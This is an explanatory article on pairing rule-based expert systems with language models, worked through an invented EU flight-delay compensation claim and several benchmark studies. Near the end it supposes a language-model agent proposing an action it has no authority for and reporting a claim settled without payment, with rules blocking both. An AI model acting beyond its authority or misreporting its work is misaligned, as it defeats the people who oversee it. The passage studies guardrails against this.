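# Combining a Rule-Based Expert System with a Language Model to Control Its Output

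## What expert systems and language models can and cannot do

An expert system is a computer program that applies explicit if-then rules to the facts of a particular case. People write the rules using the knowledge of experts such as doctors, tax officers and lawyers. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers built the first expert systems in the 1960s, and companies bought them in large numbers in the 1980s. Language models reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022. A hybrid system divides a task between the two. Usually, the language model reads the documents and writes the prose, and the rules determine what follows from the facts.

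Engineers combine expert systems with language models because the two have different weaknesses. An expert system always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts and can list the steps that led to it, but it cannot interpret free-form text such as a letter. A language model can interpret a letter in almost any wording and write a good reply, but the way it generates text does not guarantee that the reply follows from the rules that should govern it.

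### The flight case

The flight case is an invented compensation claim, small enough to work through by hand. A passenger flew from Vienna to Lisbon, a distance of about 2,300 km, on 12 November 2026. A consumer advice office has two documents. In an email, the passenger complains of landing "nearly four hours late" and asks what the airline owes. In a letter, the airline gives the scheduled arrival as 14:10 and the actual arrival as 17:50. The delay is therefore 3 hours 40 minutes, or 220 minutes. The airline explains that mechanics had to replace a worn hydraulic pump and calls this technical fault an extraordinary circumstance. It refuses to pay but offers a 150-euro voucher as a gesture of goodwill.

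The amounts come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004). Article 7 sets 250 euros for flights of 1,500 km or less, 400 euros for longer flights within the EU and for other flights between 1,500 and 3,500 km, and 600 euros for the rest. Distance means great-circle distance, the shortest path over the globe. Read on its own, the regulation gives this passenger no compensation, because it grants compensation only for cancellation and denied boarding. For a delay, Article 6 provides only meals, phone calls, a hotel if the wait runs overnight, and a ticket refund if the delay is at least five hours.

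The right to compensation for a long delay comes from the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in Sturgeon (2009) that passengers who arrive three hours or more late can claim the same sums. An expert system built from the regulation alone would reject this claim, even though every step of its reasoning would be valid.

Airlines have one defence under Article 5(3). They need not pay if they can prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and that all reasonable measures would not have prevented it. In Wallentin-Hermann (2008) the Court read this narrowly, requiring the event to be both outside an airline's normal activity and beyond its actual control. A part that wears out does not qualify, because keeping aircraft in repair is part of an airline's normal activity.

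These are the rules as of December 2026, and they hold until a recent EU revision starts to apply on 23 October 2027, as UnserTirol24's *Neue EU-Regeln für Flugreisende ab Oktober 2027* (2026) confirms. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *Air passengers' rights*, reported a parliamentary vote of 646 to 12 on 7 July and the Council's approval on 13 July. The revision entered into force on 22 October 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/2202, according to the claims company SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Air passenger rights*, an official page last reviewed in July 2026, lists the same three amounts and a three-hour threshold.

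For this route the sum would be 400 euros under either version. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/… amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) keeps the amounts, writes the right to compensation for delay into the text, and turns the Court's two-part test into a definition with a list of examples. A careless programmer could miss that the revised text requires a delay "exceeding three hours", while Sturgeon requires three hours or more, so a flight exactly 180 minutes late meets the threshold only under Sturgeon.

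Four rules are enough for the claim:

| Rule | If | Then | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance band | both airports are in the EU and the distance is over 1,500 km | band = medium | Article 7(1)(b) and 7(4) |
| Delay threshold | the delay at arrival is 180 minutes or more | long delay = true | Sturgeon |
| Extraordinary circumstances | a technical fault caused the delay, and the fault came from wear or poor maintenance | extraordinary = false | Article 5(3), Wallentin-Hermann |
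| Amount | band = medium, long delay = true, extraordinary = false | compensation = 400 euros | Article 7(1)(b), Sturgeon |

The four rules omit Article 3's requirements that the passenger have a confirmed reservation, check in on time and travel on a fare open to the public. The flight case assumes the passenger meets them. On routes where compensation is 600 euros, an airline may halve it if the delay is under four hours, so a system for those routes would need a fifth rule.

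### Facts, rules and the inference engine

The table is a rule base, the set of if-then rules that an expert system keeps separate from the program that applies them. The facts are the details of one case, stored as named fields with values, such as "delay = 220 minutes". The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts and derives conclusions. It contains nothing about aviation, so it would work unchanged if someone replaced the table with rules on parking fines. A lawyer can read and correct the table without touching the program.

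An engine can work in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine checks every rule against the stored facts, and when all of a rule's conditions hold, it stores the conclusion as a new fact. On the first pass in the flight case, Vienna and Lisbon are both in the EU and 2,300 is more than 1,500, so the engine adds "band = medium". The delay of 220 minutes is above 180, so it adds "long delay = true". The cause is a technical fault and its origin is wear, so it adds "extraordinary = false". The amount rule needs all three of these new facts, so it first applies on the second pass, when the engine adds "compensation = 400 euros". A third pass adds nothing new, so the engine stops.

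Backward chaining starts from the question. The engine takes "compensation = ?" as its goal and looks for a rule whose then-part sets that field. Only the amount rule does, so its three conditions become three smaller goals. The engine uses the distance rule to determine the band and finds that rule's conditions among the facts. It uses the delay rule to check for a long delay and finds 220 minutes. It uses the extraordinary circumstances rule to check for those circumstances and finds the worn pump. Every goal has an answer, so the engine returns 400 euros.

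Forward and backward chaining reach the same sum but use different facts. A forward engine derives everything it can, including conclusions nobody requested. If the rule base had covered meals and hotels, it would have worked those out too. A backward engine looks up only what the goal requires. If the plane had arrived two hours late, the engine could have stopped at the delay rule without looking for the cause. When a fact it needs is missing, a backward engine can ask the user for it, so backward chaining suits interviews.

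Either way the engine can keep a proof trace, the record of which rules and facts led to a conclusion:

```
compensation = 400 euros          amount rule
  band = medium                   distance rule
    both airports in the EU       email
    distance = 2,300 km           airport coordinates
  long delay = true               delay rule
    delay = 220 minutes           arrival times in the letter
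  extraordinary = false           extraordinary-circumstances rule
    cause = technical fault       letter
    origin of fault = wear        letter
```

An airline that disputes the result has to challenge a particular line of the trace. The trace shows that the conclusion follows from these rules and facts, but it is not evidence that the rules state the law correctly or that someone copied the arrival time correctly.

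### MYCIN and the decline of expert systems

The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on severe bacterial infections. It held around 500 rules and worked by backward chaining, printing a question whenever it needed a fact about the patient. A typical rule used the type of infection, the site of the culture and the likely point of entry to suggest an organism. Since medical evidence is rarely conclusive, each rule carried a certainty factor. Two rules that supported the same organism with factors of 0.7 and 0.4 gave a combined factor of 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. The Stanford group later removed the medical rules and named the remaining engine EMYCIN, and colleagues added rules about lung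 function to it.

MYCIN performed well in a blinded test that Victor Yu and colleagues reported in 1979. Outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients and found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65 percent of ratings, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's faculty. The test was small and covered only the narrow field for which the group had tuned the rules. No hospital ever put MYCIN into routine use, partly because each consultation required a long session of typing at a terminal.

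Later systems did go into commercial use, and many of them lost ground for two reasons. One was the cost of knowledge. A specialist programmer had to interview experts for months, turn habits that the experts had never put into words into rules, and then discover in testing which exceptions everyone had forgotten to mention. Rules also cost money to maintain. (Language models can now draft rules from text, which changes this calculation, though someone still has to check the drafts.)

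The other was failure on inputs that the rules did not foresee. John McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease well before then, a possibility the rules did not account for.

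The four flight rules are no better, because they have no field for a diversion. Suppose the plane had diverted to Faro and the passengers had finished the journey by bus. In the revised regulation, the European Parliament and Council count a diverted flight that cannot continue to its destination as a cancellation. The engine would instead take whatever arrival time someone had typed in, perhaps that of the landing in Faro, and derive a definite answer from it.

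### Keeping "unknown" apart from "false"

Under the closed-world assumption, an engine treats any statement it cannot derive as false. This is sensible when the record is complete. For example, if a name is not on an airline's passenger list, that person had no booking. Most databases and the logic programming language Prolog work this way. Under the open-world assumption, if the engine can derive neither a statement nor its opposite, the result is "unknown".

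The choice between a closed-world and an open-world engine matters because the documents people send in are rarely complete. If the airline's letter leaves out the arrival times, a closed-world engine cannot derive "long delay = true", so it sets the value to false and rejects a valid claim. An open-world engine returns "unknown", and the office can ask the airline for the times.

If a rule requires all its conditions to hold, one false condition makes the result false, even when others are unknown. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the result is unknown. So a two-hour delay defeats the claim even if nobody finds out what went wrong with the aircraft.

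The defence of extraordinary circumstances needs more care. If the airline had written only "a technical fault", without mentioning a worn pump, the origin of the fault would be unknown. The rule on extraordinary circumstances could not apply, and the engine could not derive the 400 euros. But the European Parliament and Council placed the burden of proof on the airline, so if it has had its chance to explain and has proved nothing, the defence fails and it owes the money. In effect, the closed-world assumption applies to this question alone, and only after the airline has had that chance. A rule base should state this in a separate rule, because an engine that treated every unknown fact as false would get the right answer here by accident and the wrong one for the missing arrival times.

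### How a language model produces text

None of these rules can be applied to the email until something converts "nearly four hours late" into a field with a value. A language model can do that and also write the reply.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it, and starts again with the slightly longer text. A formula called softmax does the conversion. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$, its probability is

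$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose a model has written "The airline owes you" and the candidates "400", "600" and "250" have scores of 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so one reply in three would name a wrong sum. At 0.5 the probability of "400" rises to about 87 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

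The scores in this example are made up, but the program does draw at random from a distribution, which is why the same input can give different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but often not all of it. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This changes the rounding in the last digits, which can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. A provider may also replace the model with a newer version, and a customer who words the same complaint differently has supplied a different input.

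The scores come from training. Developers first adjust the network until it predicts a huge body of text well, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network picks up a lot of true information this way, because true statements help to predict text. But the same procedure produces both true and false sentences, and the false ones are just as grammatical and sound just as confident. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its source or the facts do not support.

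The revised flight regulation shows how a language model can give outdated advice. In July 2026, Kiorri and Yilmaz reasonably expected the new rules to take effect from mid-2027, but the date turned out to be 23 October 2027. A model whose training text ended in summer 2026 could fluently state the earlier date, and a passenger whose flight was delayed in August 2027 would then get advice based on rules that did not yet apply.

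Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can search documents and run programs, which removes many such errors. A good model that gets the four rules as text will normally reach 400 euros as well, so a hybrid system is worth building only if it improves on the model alone. The model alone provides no guarantee, because its written reasoning is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. A proof trace, by contrast, lists the steps that the engine carried out.

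### Constraining and grounding

Controlling a language model's output can mean constraining it or grounding it. Constraining limits what the model may say, for example by allowing only four specific amounts or certain fields, forbidding legal advice, or setting a maximum of 200 words. The strictest form, constrained decoding, blocks forbidden tokens while the model is writing. Grounding ties each statement to something that supports it, such as a passage in a source, a stored fact or a conclusion the engine has derived.

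Text can satisfy a constraint without being supported by the sources, or be supported and still violate the constraint. Suppose any sum in the reply must be 0, 250, 400 or 600 euros. "The airline owes you 600 euros" satisfies this constraint but is wrong, because no fact or derivation in the flight case leads to 600. Tightening the list would not fix that error. The letter fully supports the sentence "The airline has offered you a voucher worth 150 euros", but a program that enforces the constraint would reject this true and useful statement because 150 is not on the list. Adding more sources would not change that.

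A statement can be grounded in a source and still be wrong, because the source can be wrong. For example, a passage in the airline's letter supports the sentence "An extraordinary circumstance caused the delay", but that sentence contradicts what the rule engine derived from the worn pump. The sentence "The airline calls the fault an extraordinary circumstance" rests on the same passage and is accurate. To tell these two sentences apart, a hybrid system has to store who made each statement and which statements the rules have since overturned.

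## Deciding whether the model needs rules beside it

An engineer can use a language model alone by pasting the four written flight rules, the email and the airline's letter into the prompt (the text the model receives) and asking what the airline owes.

A hybrid system takes far more work than a prompt, which can be written in an afternoon. Someone has to write the rules in a formal notation, name the fields, connect the engine and keep all of it up to date. The extra work is justified only if it reduces errors enough or if the proof trace is valuable enough.

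### Long protocols

The closest comparison is *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, which compares hybrids with models working alone on the same tasks. The researchers fixed the designs and success criteria before the runs. They used FrameX, the rule engine behind their own applications.

The main test used synthetic intake protocols, which are fixed questionnaires like those a clinic or insurer uses to open a new case. Each had between 4 and 96 questions. In the hybrid, rules chose each question and derived the decision, while the language model phrased the questions and judged the answers. In the model-only version, the language model had all the rules in its prompt and applied them itself as it held the conversation.

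The hybrid reached the right decision in all 770 runs, which puts its true error rate below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence, at least for protocols like these. With up to 48 questions, the model alone was almost as accurate, getting at least 58 of 60 runs right. It got 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of those 50 errors as unsafe, so users could not rely on the model to err on the side of caution.

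The decline was also more sudden than a constant chance of error per question would explain. If the model alone had a 0.7 percent chance of error on every question, it would get about 0.64 of runs right at 64 questions (0.993 to the power of 64) and about 0.51 at 96, close to the measured rates of 0.65 and 0.52. But at 48 questions the same chance predicts about 43 correct runs out of 60, and the model got at least 58. A source of error that had barely shown at 48 questions had therefore appeared by 64. An engineer who tests a prompt with 20 rules and finds no errors has learned little about how the model will do with 80.

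These figures are for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and 30 of 30 in the hybrid.

The St. Gallen group also tried six local models, which run on the user's own hardware, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). For single decisions, a model with 9 billion parameters was good enough for the hybrid. None of the six met the criterion alone, and whether a model reasoned mattered more than its size. The models differed in family and in whether they reasoned, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size and gives only a rough idea of how large a model a hybrid needs. The result is still useful to an advice office that may not send its clients' letters to an outside company.

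### Telephone triage

At first, the hybrid did worse than the model alone in one comparison, on telephone triage, where the system has to decide how urgently a caller needs care. Handschuh and colleagues used 14 simulated callers and 280 runs. The model alone was right in 274 of them and the hybrid in 243.

All the hybrid's errors came from one fault in the judge, the language model call that decides whether a caller's answer meets a given criterion. The rules had worked correctly, but the verdicts they received were wrong. Because the system had stored every verdict with its reason, the researchers could find the fault and correct it in one place. The hybrid was then right in 278 of 280 runs, but those runs used the same callers that had revealed the fault. The fairer figure is 199 of 200, from new callers. The two designs were now equally accurate, and the hybrid cost less per call.

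The first result is a reason not to expect rules to raise accuracy by themselves, since a rule base passes on whatever errors the language model makes in reading. The better argument for the hybrid is that its errors are easier to repair. When a model alone gets 6 of 280 calls wrong, there is usually no single component to correct. An engineer can reword the prompt, but then has to rerun everything to check whether the new wording broke something else.

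### Exact lists and the cost of reading

The gap between the model alone and the hybrid was largest when an answer depended on many documents. The St. Gallen group asked ten questions about a portfolio of 100 agreements in 376 documents. The model alone handled single decisions and chains of four steps correctly, but none of its six exhaustive lists was exact. The hybrid answered all ten questions correctly. Its language model read each document once and stored what it found as facts, and rules then compiled the lists.

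A list drawn from 100 agreements is wrong if it leaves out even one that belongs on it. An engine applies the same rule to every stored record without skipping any. The model alone ran at low effort, a setting that limits how much it reasons, so a higher setting might have narrowed the gap. The advice office would face the same kind of question if it asked which of its 300 open claims involve both a delay of three hours or more and a technical fault.

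The lists had a price. Extraction, which turns the documents into fields and values, cost 43.6 cents once. The model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If a question to the hybrid costs $h$ cents after extraction, the hybrid is cheaper once the number of questions $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{43.6}{1.2 - h}$$

If an engine answers later questions without calling a language model, those questions cost nothing, and the hybrid is cheaper in total from the 37th question on. If a model call to phrase each answer costs 0.4 cents, the hybrid is cheaper from the 55th. If the call costs 1.2 cents or more, the hybrid never becomes cheaper. New documents add little to the total, since reading one costs about 0.12 cents.

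This calculation leaves out the cost of the engineer's time. If one day of work on the rules costs 500 dollars, a saving of 1.2 cents per question covers it after about 42,000 questions. Running costs will therefore seldom be the deciding factor for a small office. If someone relies on an incomplete list, the error can cost far more than either system.

### Where the model alone was good enough

Handschuh and colleagues report cases in which their hybrid of rules and a model was unnecessary. On a tidy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It took a third of the hybrid's time and cost 0.28 cents per case instead of 0.72. In the protocols of 64 and 96 questions, the two designs cost about the same once the researchers counted the discount that providers give on repeated input. One small model extracted facts less accurately in the hybrid than alone, because a strict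 rule about quotations rejected correct values.

The flight case has two short documents, four rules and one question, so it resembles the five-document review. If this passenger were the office's only client, building an engine would waste money.

The St. Gallen figures may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one engine, tested by its own users, and mostly from synthetic cases and one model family. Real callers ramble and contradict themselves, which makes the judge's work harder, and these protocols may not capture that difficulty. The threshold of 64 questions applies to one model on one kind of task and may well differ for a newer model.

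### Other tests of models applying stated rules

Several independent groups have tested models on written rules, some taken from law and some written by the groups themselves. For *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) collected 95 rules on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and US income tax and wrote 816 problems that require them. They gave each model the rules as text. With one worked example, OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, solved 63 percent of the easiest baggage problems and 46 percent of the hardest. GPT-4o solved 32 and 5 percent.

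Those models are long out of date, but how they failed is still worth knowing. They mostly failed to apply rules that hold only in some cases. For example, one airline charges only the higher of two fees when a bag is both too heavy and too large, but a model added fees of 200 and 30 dollars and charged 230. Irrelevant rules in the prompt made performance worse. Accuracy was more closely correlated with the share of necessary rules a model used than with errors in applying them. A model that uses nine of the ten rules a problem needs has recalled 90 percent of them, but its answer is probably wrong. A forward-chaining engine checks every rule on every pass, so it cannot leave out a rule in this way.

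*TaxCalcBench* (2025), by Michael Bock and colleagues, tests language models on 51 US tax return cases. The best models of mid-2025 calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested models from autumn 2026 on the same set of cases, using the rules for tax year 2025. In one condition, the model worked out the return itself from the official instructions, with or without web search. In the other, the model turned the instructions into a program and corrected it against separate example returns, and the program then calculated the return. A return counted as correct only if every line was right.

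| Model | Model alone | Model alone with web search | Program, first draft | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not tested | 62.5% | 95% |

The last column gives the better of two repair methods. GPT-6 alone got 83 percent of individual lines right but only 38 percent of returns, because later lines on a tax form depend on earlier ones, in chains of up to 30 steps.

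The comparison somewhat favors the programs. The test supplies each taxpayer's figures ready for use, so no program had to find them in a letter. The model alone was not allowed to write a program for the arithmetic, as a current model normally would. Web search raised GPT-6's score by 28 points, which suggests that some of its errors came from missing material rather than poor reasoning. Han and colleagues also give the size of the test set as 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 for the model alone and 40 for the programs, so the two may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. The 34-point gap between GPT-6 with web search and its repaired program is still too large for these details to explain fully.

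Language models have trouble applying rules in other areas as well as in tax law. *DeonticBench* (Guangyao Dou and colleagues, 2026) has 6,232 tasks on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law. The best models remained weak on its harder parts, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up the statutes as they worked. This raised the best results, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks while using far more tokens.

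Some tests measure more than how well a model applies rules. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers food assistance in the United States, with 71.7 percent of answers correct. On Vals AI's *tax agent bench*, which gives partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88 percent on calculations and 73 percent on forms and filings. GPT-5.5 scored 44 percent on finding the right rule, and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored 81 percent. Someone still has to put the right rule into an engine and notice when that rule changes, because the engine does not find the law itself.

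The system also has to detect when a fact is missing. In a test by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, the model can get part of each taxpayer's information only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right question. The group tested nine models and found that tax filing is still difficult for them. Detecting missing facts is easy for a rule engine with an open-world assumption.

### The price of errors and refusals

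A percentage of correct answers treats all errors alike and counts a refusal as a failure. In practice an error can cost thousands, while a refusal costs only the fee of the person who takes over. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put prices on both. They used 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of the US tax code. With $y$ as the tax a person owes and $\hat{y}$ as the tax the system calculates, both in dollars, the cost of one case is

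$$
\text{cost} = \begin{cases}
\hat{y} - y & \text{if } \hat{y} > y \\
0.2\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y - \hat{y} > \max(5000,\ 0.1\,y) \\
270 & \text{if the system refuses} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Jurayj and colleagues count a 3,000-dollar overpayment as a loss of 3,000 dollars. If a taxpayer owes 40,000 dollars and declares 30,000, the cost is a 20 percent penalty on the missing 10,000, or 2,000 dollars. Small underpayments cost nothing. A refusal to answer costs 270 dollars, the amount an average American spends on filing a return. The average cost over all cases is the break-even price, the lowest fee at which a firm that pays for its own errors would not lose money. This price leaves out the cost of running the models, which was under a dollar per question.

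GPT-5 alone got 76 cases right and 24 wrong, for a break-even price of 299 dollars. A firm that refused every case and sent everyone to an accountant would have needed only 270 dollars. The researchers then gave GPT-5 statutes that people had translated into Prolog and five similar solved cases. The model only had to translate the facts of the case, and the Prolog engine calculated the tax. This hybrid got 86 cases right, got 9 wrong and refused 5, and the break-even price fell to 15.78 dollars.

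The uncertainty in the 299-dollar figure is almost as large as the figure itself, because a few large errors dominate it. The same effect appears with GPT-4.1, an older model. With the same Prolog statutes, it got 87 right and 8 wrong, slightly better than GPT-5 on both counts, but its break-even price was 248 dollars because its errors were more expensive.

Refusals were useful even when the system got fewer cases right. When GPT-5 had to translate the statutes as well as the facts, it got only 53 cases right, far fewer than on its own. But the system refused to answer when a translated program failed to run, so it refused 34 cases and got only 13 wrong. The price was 123 dollars, less than half that of the model alone. None of these prices includes the cost of translating nine sections of law by hand, which a firm would have to spread over its customers.

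The advice office can do a similar calculation. Suppose a staff member's check costs 20 euros and wrongly telling a passenger that nothing is due costs that passenger 400. The system should then hand a rejection to a person whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20/400, or 5 percent. That chance is hard to estimate, and Handschuh and colleagues advise against using the model's own confidence to estimate it. An "unknown" result from the engine at least identifies one kind of doubtful case without such an estimate.

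### Good rules behind a weak reader

The best hybrid in the tax experiment missed 14 of 100 cases. The same Prolog rules solve all 100 when people enter the facts by hand, so the failures came from the step in which the language model turned the text of a case into facts.

A rule-based system can give wrong recommendations when a language model misreads the facts it supplies to the rules. OncoDoc2 is an expert system for breast cancer treatment with 69 clinical questions and 2,305 possible paths through them, and doctors at the Tenon Hospital in Paris used it between 2007 and 2009. In *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models*, Delourme, Redjdal and colleagues (2025) had language models answer its questions from patient summaries. They chose models with 7 billion parameters that could run inside the hospital, to protect patient data. On 30 patients,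 the models answered 75.57 percent of the questions correctly, but only 5 of the 30 resulting recommendations (16.67 percent) matched those the doctors had reached with the same system. One wrong answer sends the patient down a different branch, where the remaining rules may not fit the patient's case.

This seems to contradict the St. Gallen result, where a slightly larger model was good enough for the hybrid. The most likely explanation is that the texts differed. Answers in a synthetic interview address one question at a time, while a hospital summary is dense, incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Current models are also much better at reading than the ones tested in Paris. Before building a rule base, an engineer should still measure how often the chosen model reads all the facts of a case correctly, because a model can get a high percentage of fields right and still make an error in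 many cases.

### Explicit reasoning or more computation

An old dispute about artificial intelligence underlies this engineering choice. Douglas Lenat spent almost four decades on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that his team wrote by hand in formal logic. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that people can trust an AI system only if it reasons explicitly. It should be able to lay out the steps behind an answer and trace each one to its source. They listed 16 abilities a trustworthy system needs, including explanation and deduction, and proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc.

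The data support a narrower version of this claim. Explicit rules made long protocols, exhaustive lists and tax returns more reliable, and stored verdicts made the triage system repairable. But with up to 48 questions, the model alone was as reliable as the hybrid, so explicit reasoning is not always necessary for correct answers. The Paris system also reasoned explicitly and still reached the wrong treatment. These experiments don't test anything as broad as Cyc, because each rule base covers a single, clearly bounded questionnaire, portfolio or body of law.

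The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the opposite view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first but then holds progress back, until someone does better with search or learning, which are general methods that improve as computation gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

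Much of the evidence suggests that models are getting better at applying rules on their own. On the easiest baggage problems, without a worked example, GPT-4o solved 2 percent and o1-preview, which spends more computation on reasoning, solved 54 percent. The best models completed fewer than a third of tax returns correctly in 2025 and two thirds in 2026, though with the help of web search. If this improvement continues, a model alone will be able to handle protocols of more than 64 questions, and perhaps any protocol that people actually use.

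But Sutton's argument is about knowledge of how to solve a problem, while the flight rules define what the right answer is. Deep Blue, the chess computer in Sutton's first example, won by massive search, but its programmers still had to give it the rules of chess. Similarly, an airline owes 400 euros for this flight because the European Parliament voted for that amount, so a system has to get the number from a text and can't find it through computation alone. The remaining question is whether a language model should interpret the text again for every claim or an engine should run a version that someone has checked once.

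The tax results suggest that general methods are overtaking manual work in writing rules. GPT-6 wrote a program for the 2025 tax forms that got 95 percent of returns right in its first draft. Han and colleagues contrast such automatic translation with Direct File, the US tax authority's own filing system, which cost 16 million dollars and took more than two years to build. The two are not equivalent, since Direct File had to serve the public, but writing rules by hand still looks like the first part of the work that will be automated. The programs that language models write are themselves rule bases, which a person can inspect and run again at almost no cost.

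If a future model matches the hybrid on its own, both on 96-question protocols and on complete tax returns, accuracy will no longer be a reason to build hybrids, though the proof trace still will be. For now, an engineer should run both designs on the same cases, at the full length and difficulty of the real task, and repeat the comparison when a new model comes out.

### Conditions that favour rules

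A prompt is usually enough when the rules are few, each question concerns a single case and a person reads every answer. Any of the following is a reason to keep the rules executable:

- One case involves dozens of rules, or a long calculation in which each line depends on earlier ones.
- Users want complete lists, exact counts or totals over many records. For the advice office this begins when it handles whole groups of claims.
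- A wrong answer costs much more than a refusal, so the system needs a dependable way to return "unknown".
- Some actions must never happen, such as a payment above a clerk's authority, whatever a letter says.
- Someone can demand the reasons for a decision, for instance an airline that disputes the claim or a court.
- The documents may not leave the building, which limits the choice to small local models. This counts in favour of rules only if tests show that such a model reads the documents well enough.
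- The rules change on known dates and the office has to apply the right version, as it will for flights before and after 23 October 2027.
- Past cases with known answers exist, so that someone can test the rules before relying on them.

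## Choosing which part of the system makes the decision

An office that has decided to build a hybrid system must also choose which part starts each step and which part makes the final decision. An engineer can connect the same rule base and language model in several ways. For example, the rule engine can set the sum before the model writes anything, or the model can answer without using the rules at all. Each arrangement prevents some errors but allows others.

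### Four moves between rules and model

Handschuh and colleagues catalogue thirteen ways of coupling a language model with rules and build all of them from four moves:

- **Request:** a rule whose conditions hold triggers a call to a model or another tool. The model sees only what the rule puts into the call.
- **Receipt:** the answer comes back as dated facts about that call.
- **Accept:** a rule turns a statement in the receipt into a fact, refuses it with a reason, or leaves it unknown.
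- **Ask:** a rule derives a question for a person, whose answer comes back as another receipt.

The engine never contacts the model itself. A separate program, the host, makes the call and writes the receipt.

In the flight case, the airline's unread letter triggers a request. The receipt contains "actual arrival = 17:50", but the delay rule cannot use this value until an acceptance rule admits it. If the letter gives no arrival time, another rule derives a question for the airline. If the office later finds that the letter concerns a different flight and removes it, every conclusion that depended on the letter disappears, including the 400 euros, but the record of the model call remains.

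### The model extracts and the rules decide

Here the model only extracts values from the letter, returning each field it finds with the passage that contains the value. The host checks that the passage appears word for word in the letter. An acceptance rule then admits the value if the passage is there and this kind of document can establish the field. An airline's letter can establish an arrival time, but it cannot establish that a fault was extraordinary, because the engine has to derive that. The engine applies the four rules to the admitted facts and gets 400 euros.

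The result always follows from the admitted facts, and each of those facts has a source passage. However, a wrong value is still admitted if it comes from a genuine passage. Suppose the letter also mentioned the return flight, which landed at 15:05, and the model reported that time instead. The engine would calculate a delay of 55 minutes and reject the claim with a valid proof trace. Catching this error requires a second reader or a cross-check, for instance against the passenger's "nearly four hours late".

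### The rules decide and the model phrases

The model can also write the reply after the engine has made the decision. Once the engine has derived 400 euros, a rule sends the model this result and the reasons for it, but not the letter or the email. The host then checks that the reply contains the sum. The model cannot change the decision, because the engine has already stored it.

Even when the rules make the decision, the language model can misstate it. Handschuh and colleagues warn that a search for "admitted" also succeeds on "not admitted". Likewise, a check that only looks for the right sum would accept "The airline does not owe you 400 euros". The model may also add something that no rule derived, such as a deadline. In a stricter version, the model leaves a placeholder for the sum and the rules fill it in afterwards, so the model never receives the number and cannot alter it.

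### The model proposes and the rules admit or refuse

Some systems let a model act as well as write, for example by sending letters or paying invoices. The model chooses each step, and a rule checks it before the host carries it out. Suppose the office asks a model to settle the claim, and the model proposes accepting the 150-euro voucher. A rule blocks this because the office has no authority to accept offers, and the model receives the reason. It then proposes sending the airline a demand for 400 euros. A rule allows this, and the host sends the letter. If the model then reports that the claim is settled, a rule checks that report too and accepts it only if the records show a payment. A limit on the number of steps stops a model that keeps proposing forbidden actions.

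As long as every action goes through the host, the system can take only permitted actions, but the model can still choose a foolish one. For example, it might send a third reminder to an airline that has ignored two, when a complaint to the authorities would have worked better.

The rules and the model can also check each other. In what the catalogue calls a fail-safe union, both give a verdict on a scale such as release, hold or block, and the system applies the stricter one. If the model fails to answer, the system treats that as "hold". A hackathon team tried this in October 2026 on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of them bad. The model alone paid 178 of the bad invoices and code checks alone paid 89, but the union paid none. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 53 of the same bad invoices (178 × 89 / 300), so they evidently missed different ones.

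The union held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held back 2. The finding that no bad invoices got through is also probably too optimistic. When the team tested another 600 bad invoices, before adding later checks, 29 got through. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the test.

### The rules decide what they cover and pass on the rest

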